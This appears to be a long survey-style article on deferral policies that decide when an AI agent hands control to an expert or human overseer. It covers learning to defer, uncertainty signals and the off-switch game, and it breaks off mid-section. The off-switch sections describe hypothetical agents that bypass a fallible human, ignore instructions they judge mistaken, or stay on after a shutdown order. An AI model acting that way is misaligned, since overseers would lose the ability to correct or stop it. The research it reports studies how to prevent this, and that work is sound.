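# Asking an Expert for Help: Deferral Policies That Hand Control from an AI Agent to an Overseer

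## What it means for an agent to ask for help, and why this can make it safer

A deferral policy is a rule that decides, at each step of a task, whether an AI agent acts on its own or hands the decision to a more capable person or system. A self-driving car with a backup driver needs such a rule, and so does a surgical robot supervised by a doctor. Research on deferral policies draws on machine learning, robotics and AI safety, and most of it starts from the observation that agents that perform well in training can fail badly when conditions change.

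In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character runs and jumps through a level and earns 10 points if it reaches a coin. It earns nothing if it hits a monster or runs out of time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent jumped over the coin and kept heading right. During training, reaching the coin and running to the right had led to the same place and the same score. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. It is hard to spot in advance because the agent looks competent until the two goals require different actions.

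When a coin appears in the middle of a level, the agent can carry on as usual, miss the coin and score zero. It can stop, but then time runs out and it also scores zero. Or it can hand control to a player that can handle levels where the coin has moved.

### The novice, the expert and the rule between them

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. A state is the situation at one moment, which in CoinRun means the positions of the character, the coin and the monsters. An action is a move the agent can make, and a reward is the number it receives afterwards. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which takes a state and returns an action or, more often, a probability for each possible action. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. The moved coin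 is an example that looks mild, since the rules and the scoring stay the same.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, wrote the handover down precisely. In their model two policies can steer the same body, which may be a game character or a robot. The novice's policy, πₙ, does well on the training tasks. The expert's policy, πₑ, does well on the tasks that the novice will meet in use. A third policy, μ, only chooses between them. At step t it takes in the state sₜ, together with a record φₜ of what went on inside the novice's network as the novice worked out its own move, and it returns

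xₜ ~ μ(sₜ, φₜ), where xₜ is either n or e.

If xₜ = n, the body carries out an action drawn from πₙ(sₜ), and if xₜ = e, one drawn from πₑ(sₜ). This third policy is the deferral policy, which Danesh and colleagues call the coordination policy. It has access to the novice's internals but not the expert's. The expert may be a person or a proprietary AI system behind a limited interface. Each request for help is called a query. Other papers call the novice a weak agent or a learner, and the expert a mentor or a supervisor.

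### Why caution alone is not enough

More practice would fix the CoinRun agent's problem. Trinh and colleagues trained a second agent on levels with moved coins, and it learned to collect them well enough to serve as the expert. An agent can learn through practice here because missing a coin does no harm outside the game.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error. Under that assumption, an algorithm can try every behaviour and keep what works. But a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well later. Developers could try to finish all the trial and error in a laboratory, where mistakes are harmless, but a sufficiently general agent will still face situations in use that did not come up in the laboratory.

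Plaut and colleagues' "Heaven or Hell" problem reduces the difficulty to a single choice. An agent starts in a state with two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, where reward is high on every later step, and the other to Hell, where it is low. The agent can never leave either one. Suppose the reward is 1 per step in Heaven and −1 in Hell, for T steps. In one possible world Action 1 leads to Heaven, and in another Action 2 does. The agent sees the same thing in both worlds before its first move, so it picks Action 1 with the same probability p in both. Its expected total is (2p − 1)T in the first world and (1 − 2p)T in the second. One is the negative of the other, so the worse of the two is never above zero. A better learning rule would not help, because the agent gets no evidence until after it has made the choice.

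Now suppose the agent can also stand still for a reward of 0. Standing still gives a total of zero, the best that an unaided agent can guarantee. A cautious agent that chooses this option avoids Hell but never reaches Heaven. An agent that can ask an expert one question before it moves collects the full T, minus the penalty for asking, because the expert tells it a fact about the world that it could otherwise learn only by risking Hell.

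There are other ways to avoid this problem, and Plaut and colleagues group the earlier literature by which one it uses. Most work assumes that errors are recoverable, for instance because someone periodically resets the agent to its starting point. Some work makes this assumption less obviously, by judging the agent only on how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By that standard an agent in Hell succeeds, since all its actions there are equally good. A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of catastrophic actions or a policy known to be safe. This works well when somebody can write the knowledge down beforehand. External help suits cases where nobody can, but where a person would recognise the danger on seeing it.

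The argument's weak point is that the agent must ask in time. A query made after the agent has entered Hell is useless, so the agent needs some sign of trouble before it acts. In Heaven or Hell, the sign is obvious because the agent has tried neither action. But the CoinRun agent has a policy that always worked before, and that policy may not become less confident when the coin is in a new place. The argument also assumes that the expert is available and mostly right. Under suitable assumptions about the world and the mentor, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often.

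### From rejecting a case to deferring it

The earliest precursor of the deferral policy is a classifier that may decline to answer. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input, and showed how the system's error and rejection rates depend on each other. Later researchers built a subfield on this idea. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides the reasons for rejecting an input into ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous when it falls in a region where the model cannot recover the right answer, perhaps because two classes overlap there. More data of the same kind may not help. An input is novel when it lies too far from anything in the training set, as CoinRun's moved coin does.

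A classifier with a reject option can abstain, but its design doesn't account for what happens to the rejected case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) took the next decision-maker into account and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and passes hard cases to a doctor. The model is poor at detecting one non-pigmented form of the disease, so a rule based on its own uncertainty would pass on all such cases. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues also proved that rejecting is a special case of deferring. With suitable penalties, the two objectives coincide when the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, which is rarely true of real doctors and judges.

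In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that when the only goal is to minimize mistakes, the best rule is to defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. They also gave a training method that recovers this rule in principle, and tested it on images, hate speech and chest X-rays.

In reinforcement learning, the idea goes back at least to Clouse's (1996) doctoral dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. Clouse's "Ask For Help" agent requested advice when its estimates of how good each action was were nearly equal. Such agents face a difficulty that classifiers do not, because an agent's action, or its failure to act, changes the state it will face a moment later, whereas a classifier can set one X-ray aside and go on to the next. Research on agents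 that ask for help and research on classifiers that defer have still not fully merged. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) describes most learning-to-defer methods as static and prone to degrade under distribution shift. Some of the newest work accounts for change over time. For example, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, 2026) models human experts whose reliability rises and falls.

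### Asking compared with being interrupted

A person can also step in without a request. Chernova and Veloso (2014), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, compared the two arrangements in a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 60 miles an hour among slower traffic and could only stay in its lane or shift one lane left or right. It had no brake, so it could not abstain, but the simulator paused whenever it asked its teacher for help. It asked for the same two reasons, novelty (the state was unlike any the teacher had demonstrated) and ambiguity (the car's confidence in its chosen action was low).

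When the car learned only by asking for help, with thresholds that adjusted to the data, it needed 504 demonstrations before it stopped asking. It still spent 1.9% of its test drive in contact with other cars, because it made these mistakes with high confidence and so never asked about them. When it learned only from correction, the teacher watched the car and, after each mistake, supplied the action it should have taken. This took 547 demonstrations and eliminated collisions in the test drive, but it required the teacher's full attention throughout, with the simulation slowed from five frames a second to two. Using both methods together took 703 demonstrations and also eliminated collisions.

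Correction alone looks better on those figures, but it led to 278 collisions during training, against 188 with correction and requests combined. A teacher who reacts to mistakes lets each one happen first, which is tolerable in a simulator but not where mistakes cause real harm. A third arrangement, in which the teacher had to guess in advance which situations to demonstrate, needed more demonstrations than correction (1,300) and had a higher collision rate (2.7%). This is one task in one simulator, but the results suggest a plausible division of labour in which the agent asks for help to prevent errors it can foresee and a human catches the ones it makes confidently.

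### How the systems differ

Systems that ask for help differ in who decides to ask, what the expert provides, whether the novice keeps learning, and whether the expert is available during training.

| System | Who decides | What the expert provides | Novice | Expert during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernova and Veloso | The agent; the teacher may also correct it | One action | Learning | Present |
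| Mozannar and Sontag | A learned rejector | The final decision on a case | Trained jointly with the rejector | Known from samples of its decisions |
| Trinh and colleagues | A threshold on a signal | One action | Frozen | Absent |
| Plaut and colleagues | The agent | One demonstrated action | Learning | Present from the first step |
| Danesh and colleagues | A separate policy | Control, step by step | Frozen | Absent |

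Gates that decide on the novice's behalf differ in how much information about the novice they use. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a gate that uses only the input, which is easy to attach to any model but typically detects only novelty. A gate that also uses the model's output can detect ambiguity if its confidence measure is good. The gate and the model can also be a single network, which lets each adapt to the other during training, but this isn't possible if the novice no longer changes. In another arrangement, which Mozannar and Sontag call the reverse of theirs, the human reviews the machine's decision and accepts or rejects it.

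An agent can ask for help without giving up control. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, distinguish deferral from clarification, in which the agent keeps control and asks for information it lacks. The system also doesn't always have to follow the expert's answer. Standard learning to defer uses the answer unchanged, while *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats it as advice that the system can learn to correct. In Danesh and colleagues' work, the expert does take control, and the deferral policy also determines when the expert gives it back.

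Freezing the novice lets developers add a deferral policy to an existing agent without retraining it, but it also means the novice cannot specialise. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this drawback with a population of two groups, a classifier too simple to handle both, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. The best classifier to pair with this expert sacrifices accuracy on the larger group to do well on the smaller one. A classifier trained without regard to the expert is fitted to both groups and does badly on both, and no later choice about when to defer can fully correct this.

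When a novice is still learning, help also changes the experience it learns from. *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020) tested a simple learning agent on the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with only 27 states. When an expert played every second move, early games took about ten moves instead of about a hundred. But the agent needed 3,000 practice games to find the best solution, compared with 1,000 when it played alone, because the expert's good moves kept it out of states it still had to explore. Letting the agent ask for help on demand gave similar results to the fixed schedule, which Bennetot and colleagues attributed to their crude trigger for asking.

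The design of a deferral policy depends most on whether the expert is available during training. Mozannar and Sontag's method requires samples of the expert's decisions, from which a system can learn where the expert is strong. Danesh and colleagues allow no contact with the expert during training, either because the novice mastered its training tasks without needing help or because the expert's time is too expensive. The deferral policy must therefore handle unfamiliar tasks and an unfamiliar expert at the same time.

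## When handing over control is worth its cost

### A single decision

A novice should ask for help when asking prevents, on average, a larger loss than the query costs. Suppose a failure costs L and a query costs c, and suppose that in the case at hand the novice would fail with probability pₙ and the expert with probability pₑ. If the novice acts, the expected loss is pₙL. If it asks, the expected loss is pₑL + c. Asking is better when

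pₙ > pₑ + c/L.

Suppose a failure means a loss of 100, a query means a loss of 3, and the expert fails 1% of the time. Asking then has an expected loss of 1 + 3 = 4, so the novice should ask when its own chance of failure exceeds 4%. Even a novice that is 95% sure of its action should ask. The threshold depends heavily on the stakes, so no single level of confidence is right for every task. If a failure meant a loss of 1,000, the threshold would fall to 1.3%, and if it meant a loss of only 10, the threshold would rise to 31%.

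The rule is only useful if the deferral policy can tell hard cases from easy ones. Suppose the costs are the same, and the novice fails on 1% of easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, and on 20% of hard ones. It loses an average of 2.9 per case if it acts alone, 4 if it always asks, and 1.3 if it asks only about hard cases. A random baseline that asks about 10% of cases loses 3.01, slightly more than never asking, because most of its queries go to easy cases the novice would have handled anyway.

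*A Query Is Not a Commitment* states the same rule for a system that can consult several experts, each with a fee that may vary by case. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) also allow several experts with different costs, and they distinguish two ways to train the system. In the single-stage version, the predictor and the deferral rule learn together. In the two-stage version, the predictor is already trained and fixed, like a frozen base policy, and is treated as one more expert. The system then learns to pick the option with the lowest cost for each input, where the cost can reflect both mistakes and computing time.

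Someone still has to express the burden of a query and the harm of a failure in the same units. YRC-Bench, a benchmark by Danesh and colleagues, does this with a formula. A hard limit on queries complicates the rule further, because asking now uses up a query that might have been more useful later.

### Decisions in sequence

When an agent takes many actions in a row, the cost of a bad one may only show up much later. The deferral policy still has two options at each step, "novice acts" and "expert acts", but it has to compare their long-run values. Let Qₙ(s) be the total reward to expect from state s onwards if the novice acts now, and Qₑ(s) the total if the expert acts now, before subtracting the cost of this query. The policy should ask when

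Qₑ(s) − Qₙ(s) > c.

A delivery robot reaches a junction. The left corridor leads to the depot, where a delivery earns a reward of 10, and the right corridor leads to a back door, where it earns 6. The robot can't turn round after choosing a corridor. In training the depot was always on the right, so the novice policy controlling the robot would turn right with full confidence. The expert would turn left. Each query to the expert subtracts 1 from the reward.

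Asking at the junction avoids a loss of 4 and incurs a query penalty of 1, so the robot ends up with 9. If it doesn't ask, one step later it is in a corridor it has never seen, and the novice's uncertainty rises only then. The expert can't reach the depot from there either, so asking in the corridor only adds the penalty and leaves the robot with 5. A deferral policy that waits for the novice's uncertainty to rise therefore does worse than one that never asks, which gets 6. Comparing the immediate rewards of the two turns would not help, because both are zero.

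Both long-run values must also allow for further queries. For example, suppose a robot needs two steps to cross a narrow ledge, and the novice would fall at either step. If the expert takes only the first step, the robot falls at the second. A calculation that assumes the novice acts alone after the first query would therefore show no benefit in asking, although two queries in a row would get the robot across. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) handles this by comparing deferral now with deferral one step later, with the same mixture of novice and expert control afterwards in both cases.

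### Deferring before the damage shows

That paper is a later version of Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), *Pre-emptive learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, which applied the idea to treatment decisions. If a treatment algorithm defers too late, the patient may already have suffered harm that is hard to reverse, but deferring too early wastes the clinician's time. In their set-up, the algorithm is a frozen base policy, and the expert is the policy that produced the historical treatment records.

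Their method starts by using those records to estimate how patients' conditions change after each treatment. Because the records are limited, many different models of the patient fit them about equally well, so the method draws a sample of plausible models instead of settling on one. The models also let the patient's responses change over the course of an episode. In each sampled model, the method works backwards from the last time step and calculates the long-run value of letting the algorithm act and of deferring. Uncertainty about the next state feeds into uncertainty about the state after it, and so on to the end of treatment. The method defers when

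P(V_novice < V_defer − c) > τ,

where V stands for long-run value and τ is a threshold the designer picks. With τ at 0.7, for example, the algorithm would hand over if deferring came out ahead by more than c in 80 of 100 sampled models.

Joshi and colleagues tested this in three simulators. They designed the first, a synthetic simulator with eight states, to require foresight. Its novice makes bad choices in states that still give a reward of +1, and those choices raise the chance of later reaching a state that gives −5. The second simulates sepsis in diabetic patients. The third simulates type 1 diabetes, and its novice starts acting at random partway through. The figures below are average total rewards, so higher is better.

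| Simulator | Novice alone | Deferral based on the next reward only | Look-ahead, assuming fixed patient responses | Look-ahead with changing responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4.88 | 4.87 | 5.94 | 5.85 |
| Sepsis | −0.83 | −0.39 | −1.46 | −0.34 |
| Diabetes | 25.8 | 64.9 | 50.4 | 65.2 |

The full method beat the unaided novice in every simulator, but the evidence that looking ahead improves on simply deferring comes mainly from the synthetic one. The short-sighted version gained nothing there because the novice's mistakes didn't lower the immediate reward. In the sepsis and diabetes simulators, random treatment did lower it, so the short-sighted version caught most of the mistakes. The difference between it and the full method was small for sepsis and within the margin of error for diabetes. In both of these simulators, modeling patients accurately mattered more than looking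 ahead. For sepsis, assuming that patients' responses stay fixed gave worse results than never deferring.

The method also shows the clinician how much of the uncertainty about a patient's outlook comes from having too little data and how much from the patient's condition being unpredictable. In one diabetes example, lack of data accounted for only about 1% of the variance at the moment of deferral, so collecting more records would have done little to help. No clinicians took part in these tests. The expert was another simulated policy, and the researchers had planted the faults the method was supposed to find.

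### What the expert can see and the records omit

Methods that learn from past decisions have trouble when the decision-makers knew something they didn't record. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mostly to patients who look frail, but don't record frailty. The drug will seem harmful in the data. Frailty is a hidden confounder here, an unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome. It also gives the system a separate reason to defer, since the doctor can see how frail the patient looks. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) was the first work to apply learning to defer to this problem.

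Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, turn the idea into a score for deferring. They assume a limit, Λ, on how far the hidden factor could have multiplied or divided a patient's odds of getting the treatment, then compute the lowest and highest average outcome that the data allow under each of two treatments. If the two ranges don't overlap, one treatment is better even in the worst case. Any overlap leaves it uncertain which treatment is better, and the uncertainty grows with the overlap. The score is the length of the overlap divided by the total length the two ranges cover.

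In the paper's worked example, the outcome could lie between 5 and 15 under one treatment and between 8 and 18 under the other. The score for deferring is the overlap divided by the total length, 7/13, or 0.54. The treatments score 0.39 and 0.61, based on the midpoints of their ranges. The system picks the option with the highest score, so it would give the second treatment even though the ranges overlap by more than half. The two treatment scores always add up to 1, so the higher one is always at least 0.5. A system that reproduced these scores exactly would therefore never defer when the overlap was below one half, which is a fairly bold rule for medicine.

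An earlier method by Ghoummaid and Shalit built each patient's actual outcome into the cost of deferring. Li and colleagues point out that in the same example this cost would be −12 if the patient's outcome was 17 and −4 if it was 9. Their score is the same in both cases, which makes it a steadier target for training. On synthetic data where the hidden factor could shift the odds of treatment about twelvefold, their method came closer to the best possible policy than the main competing methods at nearly every assumed value of Λ. But users have to choose Λ themselves, and its true value cannot be determined from the data. The objective also does not include the doctor's time, so a hospital would have to add a query cost before using it to decide how often to call a doctor.

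### Switching between two drivers

So far the only cost has been for the query itself. Changing drivers can also have a cost, because a person who takes the wheel needs a moment to work out what is going on. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) includes three costs at every step: one for what happens on the road, one for whoever is in control, and one for switching. Because of the switching cost, the decision depends on who was in control at the previous step as well as on the state.

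The switching cost can keep the human in control through a stretch that the machine could handle. Suppose human control costs 0.5 per step, each switch costs 2, and the car has one easy step between two dangerous ones. Handing control to the machine for that step saves 0.5 but requires two switches, which cost 4, so the total cost is lower if the human keeps driving.

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues model the problem as a two-layer Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the upper layer, the system picks a driver, and the driver picks an action. In the lower layer, the action leads to the next state. If v(s, d) is the lowest expected cost from state s when driver d was last in control, then

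v(s, d) = min over d′ of { control cost of d′ + cost of switching from d to d′ + expected [ road cost + v(s′, d′) ] },

where s′ is the next state. The system can solve this by working back from the end of the trip, much as Joshi and colleagues do. When it doesn't know how the drivers or the road behave, it estimates both from experience. It plans as if the unknowns were as favourable as the data so far allow, which leads it to try options it knows little about.

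The method was tested on a simulated three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars. The machine had trained on roads without traffic. The simulated human made noisy judgements but handled heavy traffic better than the machine. Over 20,000 short trips, the system learned to let the machine drive on quiet roads and to hand over to the human in traffic. Its regret, the total amount by which it did worse than the best switching policy, grew more and more slowly, while regret grew steadily for either driver alone.

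With one human and one machine, a standard learning algorithm did about as well as the two-layer version. The two-layer version was clearly better with ten different human drivers, because it could reuse what it learned about the road with one driver when working with the others. It learned by letting both human and machine drive and counting the collisions, so it needs an expert who is present throughout training and a setting where collisions are acceptable. It also assumes that people drive the same way whether or not they have just taken control, which the researchers acknowledge is often untrue.

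### Why an agent would choose to defer

With a frozen novice, a separate policy decides who acts. But an agent that chooses all its own actions in pursuit of a goal has a reason to avoid asking for help, or even to disable its off switch, if a human might stop it from reaching that goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such an agent would leave the human in control.

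In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth U or 0, whichever is larger. On average, then, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The best the robot can do without asking is max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

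E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting never does worse, and it does strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. This argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. Waiting for a lightning strike that might switch the robot off would have no such benefit, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the action is bad.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the assistant is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking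 without asking is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5.

This game has no query cost. With a query cost of 3, the unsure assistant would still ask, but the confident one would book without asking, as under the one-step rule. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* makes the same objection with the example of a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. Such a robot would be safe but almost useless, so a robot that weighs the cost of asking will sometimes act without permission. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the cost of sending a message can also change the best strategy.

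#### Overconfident agents and fallible humans

An agent that is certain of U gains nothing from asking. Asking does no harm if the human is perfectly rational, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human might make a mistake, the agent has an incentive to bypass them. This holds even when the agent's certainty is misplaced, which is more dangerous. Making the agent as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. They found that this loss in usefulness was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

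Human error weakens the case for deferring even when the agent is unsure. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, in their example, should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting as

Δ = σ² × (how strongly the human's approval tracks U) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

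The advantage of handing over control grows as the robot becomes more uncertain and as the human's judgement improves. The term after the minus sign is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

Neth shows that even a small chance of human error can make deferring not worthwhile for an agent that is already confident. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because she misjudges what she wants or the assistant mishears her. For the confident assistant, the value of deferring drops from 40.5 to 40.5 − 41ε, which is below the 40 it expects without deferring once ε passes about 1.2%. The unsure assistant can tolerate much more error. Its value of deferring is 18 − 26ε, so it should keep deferring until Alice is wrong about 31% of the time.

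One reply is that an agent should ignore bad instructions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on that person's inferred preferences than by following orders literally. Neth accepts that the agent's choice can be reasonable if its initial beliefs are reasonable. But designers made agents uncertain about human preferences because they could not specify those preferences correctly, and they have no obvious way to check that the agent's initial beliefs about them are any better. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programmer errors in the agent's model of reward can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. This objection applies however capable the agent is, because more careful reasoning does not correct bad initial beliefs.

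Deferring also differs from learning, in which the agent hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself. Such an agent can never expect to do worse by listening, but when ε is 2%, the confident assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

#### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the human perfectly rational but give each side different information. A user wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI assistant knows only whether the deletion code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

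| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best strategy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code straight away, which risks little, and waits only when the code is modern. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision correctly and the average would be 2. So the expert's judgement is more useful when the request for help includes what the agent has seen. However, Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the best-performing AI defer less.

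Repetition causes another problem. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a game of 100 rounds in which a robot proposes an action and is told to shut down. The robot learns that the action was bad, but some other action might be good in the 99 rounds left, so it stays on, does nothing this round and proposes something else in the next. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" removes the incentive to stay on after being told to shut down, provided the human uses the two answers correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a related worry about their own model, in which the human is the only source of information about U. An agent with another source could disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide for itself.

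Some later proposals do not rely on uncertainty to produce deference. *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers when to apply limited human oversight, without requiring the agent to be unsure of what people want. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent separate objectives for deferring, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth and limiting side effects, and weights them so that success at the task always ranks last. However confident it was, an agent built this way would have no reason to trade deference for a better result on the task, and it would presumably obey even an overseer with poor judgment, such as a toddler.

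## Signals that tell an agent it needs help

The rules for when to ask for help compare chances of failure or long-run values, neither of which is available to a deployed agent. The agent has to rely instead on a signal, a number it can compute during the task, and ask for help when that number crosses a threshold. Signals can be computed from the novice's output, its inputs, disagreement among several models, or a prediction of how the task will end.

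### The novice's own output

A novice with a fixed menu of K actions finishes its calculation with one raw score per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest signal is the maximum probability, the largest of the pᵢ. The margin is the largest probability minus the second largest. The entropy,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

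is zero when one action has all the probability and reaches its highest value, ln K, when all the actions are equally likely. The agent asks for help when the maximum probability or the margin is low, or when the entropy is high. Here are the three signals for a confident novice and an unsure one, each with four actions:

| Novice | Action probabilities | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
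| Confident | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Unsure | 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

The signals agree here, but they can conflict. A novice split evenly between two actions has a margin of 0, a maximum probability of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69. A second novice with probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 has a margin of 0.20, a maximum probability of 0.40 and an entropy of 1.33. The first novice is less sure according to the margin, but the second is less sure according to maximum probability and entropy.

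Trinh and colleagues also used the probability of the action the novice drew. The confident novice in the table draws one of its three unlikely actions on one step in ten. On those steps, this signal would trigger a request, while the other three signals would not change.

Softmax throws away some information. The logits (5, 2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, −2, −3) produce identical probabilities, with a maximum of 0.93, although the first set is higher by 3 throughout. Energy keeps track of that level:

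E = −ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The two sets have energies of −5.07 and −2.07. Developers hope that familiar inputs will produce large logits and therefore low energy. Danesh and colleagues use negative energy as a confidence score and have the agent ask for help when the score is low. (Their main text gives the formula with the opposite sign, but that version would request help in the states with the largest logits.) The level of the logits is an unreliable signal, though. If the training objective depends only on the probabilities, it does not directly reward any particular level, so developers have to check whether the level drops in unfamiliar states.

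Output signals mainly detect ambiguity, and some ambiguity is harmless. A car that can pass an obstacle equally well on either side may assign half its probability to each, but it needs no help. The problem is worse for robots controlled by generative models, which can produce many different motions for the same task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that the actions sampled from such models can vary greatly from one moment to the next. Its monitor, Sentinel, checks whether successive plans are consistent. It also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. This second check is meant to catch robots that stall while repeating the same action, which a consistency check would miss.

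### Unfamiliar inputs

A novelty detector measures how far an observation lies from the training data, regardless of which action the novice chooses. Trinh's and Danesh's groups both used deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD). Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues designed it in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018) to learn from normal examples alone, which suits a novice that has never seen the situations it will struggle with.

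The method trains a separate network, φ, that turns each observation x into a point in space. Before training, it runs some of the data through the network and fixes a centre, c, at the average of the resulting points. It then adjusts the network's weights, W, to minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) ‖W‖²,

where the first term is the average squared distance from the centre and the second discourages large weights. To bring all the training data close to one point, the network has to pick up on what the examples have in common. An observation that lacks those common features should land further out. Its anomaly score is its squared distance from the centre:

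s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖²

If the centre is at (1, 2), an observation at (1.3, 2.4) scores 0.25, and one at (3, 2.5) scores 4.25. The agent should ask for help when the score is high. The appendix by Danesh and colleagues instead describes handing over control when the score falls below the threshold, which would select the most familiar states unless their code also flips the sign.

The network could trivially minimize the distances by sending every input to the centre, but the detector would then be useless. Ruff and colleagues prove that this solution exists if training can move the centre, or if the network's hidden layers include bias terms (constants added regardless of the input). They therefore fix the centre in advance and leave out the bias terms. A second version also learns the radius of a sphere around the centre, and a setting ν caps the share of training examples that may fall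 outside it.

Developers can feed the detector raw images or the novice's internal features, the numbers that its network computes on the way to an action. In a raw CoinRun image, the coin covers very few pixels, so the detector can miss its position among changes in the background and the monsters. Internal features are more compact, but they contain only what the novice learned to represent. A novice that could always succeed by running right did not need to represent the coin, and Trinh and colleagues suspect that theirs did not, in which case no detector using those features could detect that the coin had moved.

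Novelty is also a different thing from danger. A new wallpaper pattern may score high and make no difference to the task.

### Disagreement among several models

Another way to detect unfamiliar states is to train several networks on the same task, starting from different random weights or using different samples of the data. Training pushes the networks towards the same answer where there is plenty of data but not elsewhere, so their answers tend to spread out in unfamiliar states.

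*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) applied this to a novice that learns by imitating an expert. The novice is an ensemble, and its "doubt" is the variance of its members' outputs. Suppose five networks output steering angles of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The average is 0.10 and the variance is 0.0002. If they output −0.5, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is still 0.10, but the variance is 0.148. A single network that had learned to output 0.10 in both cases would not reveal this difference.

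The novice may act only if its doubt is below a threshold χ and the squared distance between its action and the expert's is below a threshold τ. Checking the second condition requires knowing what the expert would do, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to call one. It was also the weaker condition when Menda and colleagues compared the two on balancing a simulated pendulum upright, with thresholds set so that the novice could act in the same number of states under each. The doubt condition let the novice act near states it had trained on, while the distance condition let it act in scattered, often dangerous regions where its action happened to match the expert's.

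Menda and colleagues acknowledge that using doubt as a measure of safety assumes experts keep away from danger, so unfamiliar states are more likely to be close to it. The assumption fails when the task requires the expert to pass close to danger repeatedly.

Several full networks are expensive to train. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues instead gave one network several output layers, or heads. Each head i makes its own estimate, Qᵢ(s, a), of the long-run value of action a in state s. The signal is the variance across the h heads, averaged over the set of actions A:

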